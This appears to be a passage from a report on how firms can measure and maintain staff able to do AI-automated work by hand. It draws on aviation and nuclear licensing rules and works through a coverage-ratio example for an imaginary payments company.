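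Checking AI-written work raises the same problem. If an AI agent can produce ten plausible software changes an hour, human review limits how many the firm can use, as *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) points out. Reviewers who lose their automated checker can apply a stricter standard. In Gan and Gan's illustration, letting reviewers reject 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent raises the share of errors they catch from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. But rejecting more good work slows the process further, so a firm that relied on this would need to plan for less output.

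### People who have left

A pilot is still in the cockpit when the autopilot fails, but a clerk or programmer whose work AI took over may have moved to another job or firm. This objection is stronger than the previous two, because practice rules can only maintain the skills of people who remain in the job.

The firm can at least see the loss as it happens by counting certificate holders, provided that certificates end when people leave, as reactor operators' licences do. It could also keep a reserve, much like a nuclear plant's inactive licence holders, by paying former staff to practise and take the test a few days a year. They would need longer to step in than a pilot does, but most office work can wait hours or days.

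Replacing the reserve as it ages is harder. Payroll data cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026) show that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak by September 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI but doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Whatever the cause, firms that stop hiring beginners will run short of experienced developers some years later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the data now collected on AI use show much more about how people apply skills they already have than about how new people acquire them. A count of certified staff also doesn't show whether new people are acquiring skills, unless the firm reports how many passed for the first time that year.

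The delay in training new people also raises the number a firm needs at the start. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, 10 per cent of capability disappears each period and new training takes four periods to help. The firm loses capability three times before the training helps, so to end with 1 unit it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372 units. Such a firm would have to start with 14 fully capable people if it needed 10.

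### Nobody licenses the work

The FAA and the NRC can stop pilots and reactor operators from working. But no outside body licenses people to answer customer messages or repair payment software without AI, so a firm would write the test, choose the pass mark and announce the result itself. The firm would have a strong incentive to make the test easy.

Nuclear plants have the same conflict of interest, but the NRC inspects their tests and can take over the testing. A firm would need a similar outside check, perhaps from its auditor, its insurer or a large customer with a right to inspect. Their oversight would still be weaker than a regulator's, because a firm can change its auditor.

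An unsupervised test would probably pass too many people. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 per cent of the group told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 per cent still did, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. These were paid volunteers with little at stake, but employees whose certificates depended on the result might be more tempted. The supervisor should therefore control the computer as well as watch the person, since ordinary search engines and code editors now include AI.

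### Who pays for the practice

Work done by hand is slower than work done by AI, so practice reduces the firm's output. The loss depends mostly on how much practice people need, which nobody knows. Suppose 30 certified people each spend four hours a month on unaided work and 16 hours a year on tests. That comes to 1,920 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. If all 30 instead worked without AI for 20 per cent of a 1,800-hour year, as Park and colleagues' proposal would suggest, the total would be 10,800 hours, or six full-time jobs.

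Staff could practice without using live work by handling last month's cases again without seeing the AI's answers and then comparing the results, which would also reveal some of the AI's mistakes. Changing how people use AI from day to day may help too. In an experiment reported in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), two groups of beginners used the same AI on the same task, but only one had to explain the code the AI produced. That group's success rate in a later repair task was 38 percentage points higher. The experiment did not test whether this would preserve an expert's skill.

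If practice is voluntary, some firms may skip it and charge less than their rivals. US airlines can't gain this advantage because they must all meet the landings minimum. Gan and Gan's model suggests that the firms with the best AI would be the most tempted to skip practice. In their illustration, an organisation that bears the full cost of its errors pays nothing extra to keep staff who can catch at least half of them, unless it has the best checker, in which case the requirement adds about 15 per cent to its costs. A firm whose customers bear most of the harm would have even less reason to pay for practice.

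Customers could change this by asking for the headcount in contracts, as they already ask suppliers for backup plans. Otherwise, a firm in a competitive market is likely to keep up the practice for long only if a common rule requires it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The nearest thing to a common rule is the European Union's AI Act, but it sets a different requirement. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and are aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, so an ordinary coding assistant would usually not be covered. The EU has postponed these duties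 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *The National Law Review* (July 2026).

Overseeing a system is a different job from doing its work. A bank could meet the Act's requirements with staff who can recognise a bad credit decision, overrule it and stop the system, even if they couldn't process the week's loan applications by hand afterwards. Gan and Gan add that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check their competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable.

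An FAA safety framework for aircraft automation records separately whether the pilot must supervise the automation and whether the pilot can do the task. For automation that needs supervision, the pilot must be able to notice a problem and take over.

An organisation covered by the Act could use its oversight training as a starting point for a certified headcount, but it would have to test manual skills separately because some people will pass only one of the tests. A retired loan officer might process applications well without knowing how the AI system tends to fail, while an analyst who monitors the system every day may never have processed an application.

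## How to count staff certified to do AI-automated work

An organisation can count the staff able to take over from an AI system in nine steps. The first four set the rules for the count, the next four remove people who do not meet them, and the last is to report the result. The running example is an imaginary payments company where an AI system finds and repairs faults in the payment software. The company has a list of 40 engineers it believes could do this by hand.

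The closest existing count comes from US nuclear plants. Every quarter, each plant calculates the share of its key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, an exercise or a real emergency in the previous eight quarters. A plant below 80 per cent loses its "green" rating. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2013), the industry's trade association, wrote the guideline for this indicator, which the NRC was still using in January 2024. The indicator measures participation, not ability, but its counting rules close several loopholes that a company counting certified staff would also face.

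### 1. Define the function and the minimum service

Each function should be narrow enough for one test to cover. "Software engineering" is too broad, but "repair a fault that stops card payments" would work. One certificate can cover two jobs if people do them in much the same way. For example, according to the NRC's *Clarified Guidance for Licensed Operator Watch-Standing Proficiency* (2007), an operator with a licence for two similar reactors can keep it active for both by working shifts at one.

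The company then decides how much of the service its staff would keep running, since they may be unable to match the AI's volume, and how many people this takes at any moment. Reactor rules offer two ways to set the number. The NRC traditionally prescribes how many licensed operators each unit must have. Under Part 53, the framework for new designs, a reactor company may propose its own minimum, and NRC staff check that this many operators would maintain the plant's safety functions in every mode of operation. A prescribed number is easier to audit, but nobody has prescribed one for repairing payment software, so the company has to estimate it from its own workload. Someone outside the department should check the estimate. The company decides to postpone upgrades and repair only the faults that stop payments, which takes three engineers on duty at all hours.

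A company with several sites needs a count for each one, unless staff can move between them quickly. The National Academies' *Actions From Federal Government Needed to Alleviate Air Traffic Controller Staffing Shortages* (2025) attributes the US controller shortage partly to a misallocated workforce, a problem that a national total would not show.

### 2. Write the standard

The standard sets out what a person must achieve, how fast and with which tools. In NEI's indicators, emergency staff have 15 minutes to classify an emergency, starting when the readings that define it become available, so any time they take to notice the readings counts. The payments company could require an engineer to find the cause within 30 minutes of the first alert and restore payments within two hours, without losing any transactions.

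"AI off" also needs a definition. For training, the FAA lists five combinations of flight director, autopilot and autothrottle, because a pilot can be without one, two or all three. The company could likewise list its own tools, such as the system that repairs faults, the assistant in the code editor, the model that ranks alerts and the AI summaries in the search engine, and decide which would still work in the outage it is planning for. If it expects one supplier to fail, staff may use another supplier's tools during the test. If it is planning for a loss of confidence in AI generally, they may use none, and fewer will probably pass.

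### 3. Choose the test and the examiner

Reactor operators take a written test of what they know and a practical test of whether they can use it. The annual practical test has at least five tasks and two simulator scenarios for each person, according to the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). In at least two of every five tasks, the usual method fails and the operator has to find another. The payments company could copy this by testing staff on five past faults, including two that the standard repair does not fix, and on a longer scenario with several faults.

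The company could combine outside and in-house testing, as the nuclear industry does. It would hire an outside examiner for first certificates and have its own staff test people for later ones, with the outside examiner regrading a sample.

People who set a test should not also train candidates for it. The NRC confirms in *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025) that people who know the content of an initial licensing examination may not train the applicants, even though plants complained that this takes too many staff. For requalification, NRC inspectors check that tests given in different weeks share less than half of their content, and that operators who helped write a test are not tested on their own questions. Someone who fails should take a new test as broad as the part they failed.

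### 4. Set the recency window

Counting events, as the airline rule does, suits fault repair better than counting time on shift, because an engineer could spend 60 hours on call without seeing a fault. When real faults are scarce, engineers could repair recorded ones, as pilots make up missing landings in a simulator. Using recorded faults also avoids the FAA's objection to quotas, since nobody would have to switch off the AI at a bad moment to reach a target.

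The payments company starts by guessing that staff need three unaided repairs in the past 90 days, and plans to adjust this rule as test scores come in. The 90-day window should move forward daily, as it does for pilots, because fixed quarters leave gaps. The NRC counts a new licence as active for the rest of the quarter in which it was issued. In the agency's example, an operator who gets a licence on 1 January and works no shifts can still take a first duty on 20 June, because the licence stays active until 30 June.

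The company also has to decide who gets credit for a repair. NEI gives drill credit to participants, coaches and evaluators, but not to observers. The NRC is stricter about shifts, and gives credit to an operator in a post beyond the required crew only if the operator is "meaningfully and fully engaged" in licensed duties. The NRC's rule is the better model for a practical skill, so credit should go to the engineer who finds the cause and makes the repair, not to a colleague who reviews it.

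### 5. Remove lapsed staff

The company should check recent practice against system logs, not managers' recollections. In 2007 the NRC reported that it was still finding operators who had not kept up their shifts, years after it first explained the rule. At the payments company, by its logs, 12 of the 40 engineers have made fewer than three unaided repairs in the window, which leaves 28 with enough recent practice.

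Trainees shouldn't be counted either. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan* (2019) notes that many facilities' staff numbers include trainees, so a facility can be above its target range without having enough certified controllers. According to the 2025 plan, the controller workforce grew by 411 in 2024, but the number of certified controllers, including those training for a new post, grew by only 108.

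Engineers whose certification has lapsed should go on a separate list. When the NRC assesses how serious problems in a requalification programme are, it includes operators with inactive licences, because they need only a minimum time on shift to become active again.

### 6. Remove people counted twice

Some people will appear on the lists for several functions. NEI counts a person with two emergency posts twice in the total and credits each drill only toward the posts it covers, so that someone who practises one job does not appear ready for both.

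NEI's method checks whether people have practised each job, but nobody can do two jobs at once. Departments can reasonably share staff if they rarely need help in the same week. If two departments rely on the same AI system, however, both will need help when it fails, so each person should count towards only one function. Five of the payments engineers are also assigned to take over fraud checks from the same AI, so the company counts them only towards fraud checks.

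Counting instructors can cause the same error. According to Georgia Tech's *National Report Urges FAA Overhaul Air Traffic Controller Hiring and Training* (2025), a certified controller who is training a newcomer can't also fully control traffic. If the company plans to retrain lapsed engineers during an outage, it has to leave their instructors out of the count.

### 7. Check the tools, access and procedures

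An engineer who passes every test still needs permission to change the software, a working diagnostic tool, and current instructions. Once AI does the repairs, a company may withdraw engineers' passwords to improve security, cancel its licence for the tool, or stop updating the instructions. Reactor operators' requalification covers changes to equipment and procedures for the same reason.

Having every engineer log in, open the tools and make a harmless change is safer than having the IT department confirm permissions from its records. NEI's treatment of warning sirens is a good precedent for handling failures. A siren that is out of service at the time of a scheduled test counts as a failure, even if it was undergoing maintenance. An engineer whose account is locked should likewise not be counted until the account works, and if all the engineers depend on one cancelled licence, the count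 is zero.

### 8. Run an unannounced exercise with the AI off

The NRC tells the plant in advance when its main requalification inspection will take place. This helps inspectors who want to see a test in progress, but it also lets staff prepare. Before a siren test, NEI forbids anything that could change the sirens' "as found" condition. An unannounced exercise similarly tests staff without giving them time to prepare.

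If the payments company keeps a drill's date secret, it could hide a bad result. NEI's drill rules help prevent this at nuclear plants. A plant must decide in advance which drills will count and can't drop one because the staff did badly. The payments company could tell its auditor the date without telling its engineers, and report the result whatever it is.

During the test, a supervisor cuts the engineers off from the AI and gives them recorded faults, while the AI keeps protecting real customers. As under NEI's rules, an attempt counts as a failure if a supervisor prompts someone towards the right answer. NEI also expects plants to remove results when a scenario has leaked. The company should do the same but publish how many results it removed, because it could use a leak as an excuse to discard poor ones.

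With eight-hour shifts, a 24-hour exercise would test nine engineers and the handovers between them. Testing all 28 would take four exercises, each with different faults because the later groups would be expecting a test. In the example, 22 of the 28 pass.

### Work out the coverage ratio

The coverage ratio is the number of people able to do a function now, divided by the number needed to run it at the stated level of service:

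coverage ratio = (people left after every check × availability) ÷ (posts × 168 ÷ weekly hours per person)

There are 168 hours in a week. Availability is the share of working time that remains after leave, illness and training. The payments company assumes 80 per cent availability.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| On the company's list | 40 |
| Made three unaided repairs in the past 90 days | 28 |
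| Passed the unannounced test | 22 |
| Not already counted for another function | 17 |
| Available in an average week (17 × 0.8) | 13.6 |

The table puts the test before the double counts because the company wants to know how many people passed, but the order doesn't affect the 17.

Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so three posts take 12.6. The company has 13.6 engineers available, a ratio of 1.08. Counting all of the original 40 engineers would inflate the ratio to 3.2. The available engineers can work 544 hours a week and the posts need 504, a margin of one person's working week. If two of the 17 resigned, the ratio would fall to 0.95.

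The 80 per cent is an assumption, but prisons have long made the same calculation. The Virginia Department of Corrections (2024) gives a statewide average of 5.13 full-time staff to fill one security post around the clock, and a study for the Minnesota Department of Corrections gives at least five. The payments company's figure is 4.2 ÷ 0.8, or 5.25. A company could replace the assumption with its own payroll data, an approach known as Net Annual Work Hours. *Staffing Analysis* (Miller and Wulff, 2006) describes its use by a Maryland county. With either method, the company should allow for absence only once, either by reducing the staff available or by raising the number needed.

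Staff may also spend part of their shift on other things. The FAA said that raising controllers' average time on position from about four hours to more than five in an eight-hour shift could be enough to meet its staffing targets, according to the radio station WFMD. The example assumes that engineers spend the whole shift on repairs. If they spent six hours out of eight on repairs, the ratio would be 0.81.

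Staffing can fall short in some weeks even when the average is correct. Suppose each of the 17 engineers is away one week in five, independently of the others. Fewer than 13 would be available in about 24 per cent of weeks, and those available would have to work overtime. With 20 engineers, a ratio of 1.27, this would happen in only about 3 per cent of weeks. A company that wants to avoid overtime should therefore aim for a ratio well above 1.

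Testing only a sample makes the ratio much less certain. If the company tested a random 14 of the 28 engineers and 11 passed, between 16 and 25 of all 28 could plausibly pass. Subtracting the same five people leaves 11 to 20, so the coverage ratio could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.27.

The ratio can also fall without anyone losing skill. If the AI's workload doubles and staff must match it, the company needs six posts, or 25.2 people, and the ratio drops to 0.54. If staff only need to repair the same urgent faults as before, the ratio stays at 1.08. The company should therefore review the minimum service whenever the AI's workload changes a lot.

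### Look for signs that the number misleads

An easy test raises the number of certified staff without improving anyone's skill. One sign of an easy test is a large gap between results on announced and unannounced tests, such as 27 of 28 staff passing the scheduled test and 22 passing the unannounced exercise. Another is higher scores on reused questions than on new ones. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) mentions a plant whose examinations had overlapped too much. Inspectors and the plant compared scores on the repeated parts with scores on examinations without repeats, found them similar, and concluded that the overlap had done no harm.

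That comparison would miss a test in which every question was easy, so an auditor should also read the questions. NRC inspectors mark a question as flawed if, for example, the candidate can look up the answer or the wording gives it away. If more than 20 per cent of the questions in a test paper are flawed, they review a second paper. The agency acknowledges that this threshold rests on expert judgement, so a company has no particular reason to copy it.

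Some engineers may practise with AI help and log the repair as unaided. Network records may show a connection to an AI service during the repair, though not if the engineer used a phone. Auditors can also compare repair times. If an engineer's logged repairs take 20 minutes and similar faults take 70 minutes under observation, the engineer may have used AI for the logged ones. Nerves could explain some of the difference, so the auditor should look for a pattern across many people.

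Managers may hold certificates for work they never do, and the nuclear rules allow something close to this. A senior operator who works only supervisory shifts keeps the right to operate the controls, although keeping the supervisory part of the licence active takes at least one full shift a quarter in a supervisory post. At the payments company, the sign would be exactly three logged repairs, all near the end of the window, by someone who never appears on the duty roster. Such a manager may still be competent, but would probably be needed as a manager in an outage rather than to make repairs.

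A company can tell that it relies on a single instructor if the same name is on nearly all the certificates. That person's leniency could then affect the whole count, and the company couldn't detect it by comparing examiners. It also couldn't have different people train and test candidates. A second examiner can regrade recordings of the tests, but the company also needs a second instructor in case the first one leaves. If each of the 12 lapsed engineers needs two sessions and an instructor can give four a week, requalifying them all would take one instructor six weeks and two instructors three.

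A company can also raise its count by choosing a longer window. Suppose 14 engineers have made three unaided repairs in the past 30 days, 28 have done so in the past 90 and 35 in the past 180. Doubling the window from 90 to 180 days would add seven people without any extra practice. An auditor can detect this by recalculating the count for several windows and asking for the test scores that justify the chosen one. NEI's indicator uses the position on the last day of the quarter, so a company that copied it could also raise its count by holding a practice week just before that day. If the daily count peaks on every reporting date, the lowest count of the quarter is a better guide.

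The easiest way to raise the ratio of certified to required staff may be to lower the requirement. In 2026 the FAA cut its target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, according to AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Hiring Plan* (2026). The television station KTVZ put the number employed at about 11,000, so the cut alone moved the FAA from 75 to 88 per cent of its target. The cut may be justified, since the agency expects better scheduling to make controllers more productive and the National Academies found inefficiencies in shift scheduling. But the controllers' union, which had no part in drawing up the plan, disputes the new calculation, according to FLYING. If an organisation reports its current headcount against both the old and new requirements, readers can separate changes in staffing from changes in the requirement.

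### 9. Report the count and what lies behind it

A percentage alone can mislead even when nobody has manipulated it. In an example in NEI's guideline, the number of key emergency staff who had taken part in a drill rises from 52 to 54 in one quarter, but their share falls from 93 to 84 per cent because the roster grows from 56 to 64. The Canadian nuclear regulator, CNSC, has a form for its *Emergency Response Organization (ERO) Drill Participation Index* with spaces for the total, the number who took part and the percentage in each of the past eight quarters. The payments company could likewise publish its count at every stage, with earlier quarters for comparison.

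| What to publish | The payments company's entry |
|---|---|
| Function and type of outage | Repairing faults that stop payments, with no AI tools |
| Minimum service | Three engineers on duty at all hours |
| Count at each stage | 40 listed, 28 recently practised, 22 passed, 17 assigned, 13.6 available |
| Coverage ratio | 1.08, and the same against last year's requirement |
| Recency window | Three unaided repairs in 90 days; lowest daily count this quarter, 25 |
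| Restoration time | Three weeks for the 12 lapsed engineers, with two instructors who are not among the 17 |
| Result of the last exercise | 28 tested without notice; four failed to find the cause in time and two lost transactions; no results removed |
| Examiners | Two, with an outsider regrading a sample |
| First-time certificates this year | Three |

The reasons people fail the exercise help show what needs fixing. NEI's 2023 draft, *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program*, would have plants count how often they missed each exercise objective over eight quarters. A plant with two misses in total would lose its green rating. At the payments company, engineers who can't find the cause need practice diagnosing problems, but lost transactions might come from a bad procedure that everyone follows.

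An outside auditor can check the report without retesting everyone. NRC inspectors compare the number of operators tested with the number licensed in the agency's own records, and ask the plant about any difference. They also read all the relevant records for one complete crew, and for at least one operator who returned from inactive status and one who failed a test, if there are any. The NRC budgets about 96 hours for this inspection every two years, including watching tests. A company's auditor could count staff from the payroll and choose which team to review, so that the department can't put forward its best one.

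Publishing the full table could show an attacker when the company is least able to cope. The company could instead give the table to its auditor and major customers, and publish only whether the ratio is above 1, the restoration time and the date of the last exercise.

The ratio and the restoration time have to be read together, especially after the AI's workload grows. If the company needed 25.2 people, recertifying all 12 lapsed engineers would raise the number certified to 29 and the ratio to 0.92. The company would still be short after three weeks of retraining, and would need at least three of the six engineers who failed the exercise to also reach the standard.
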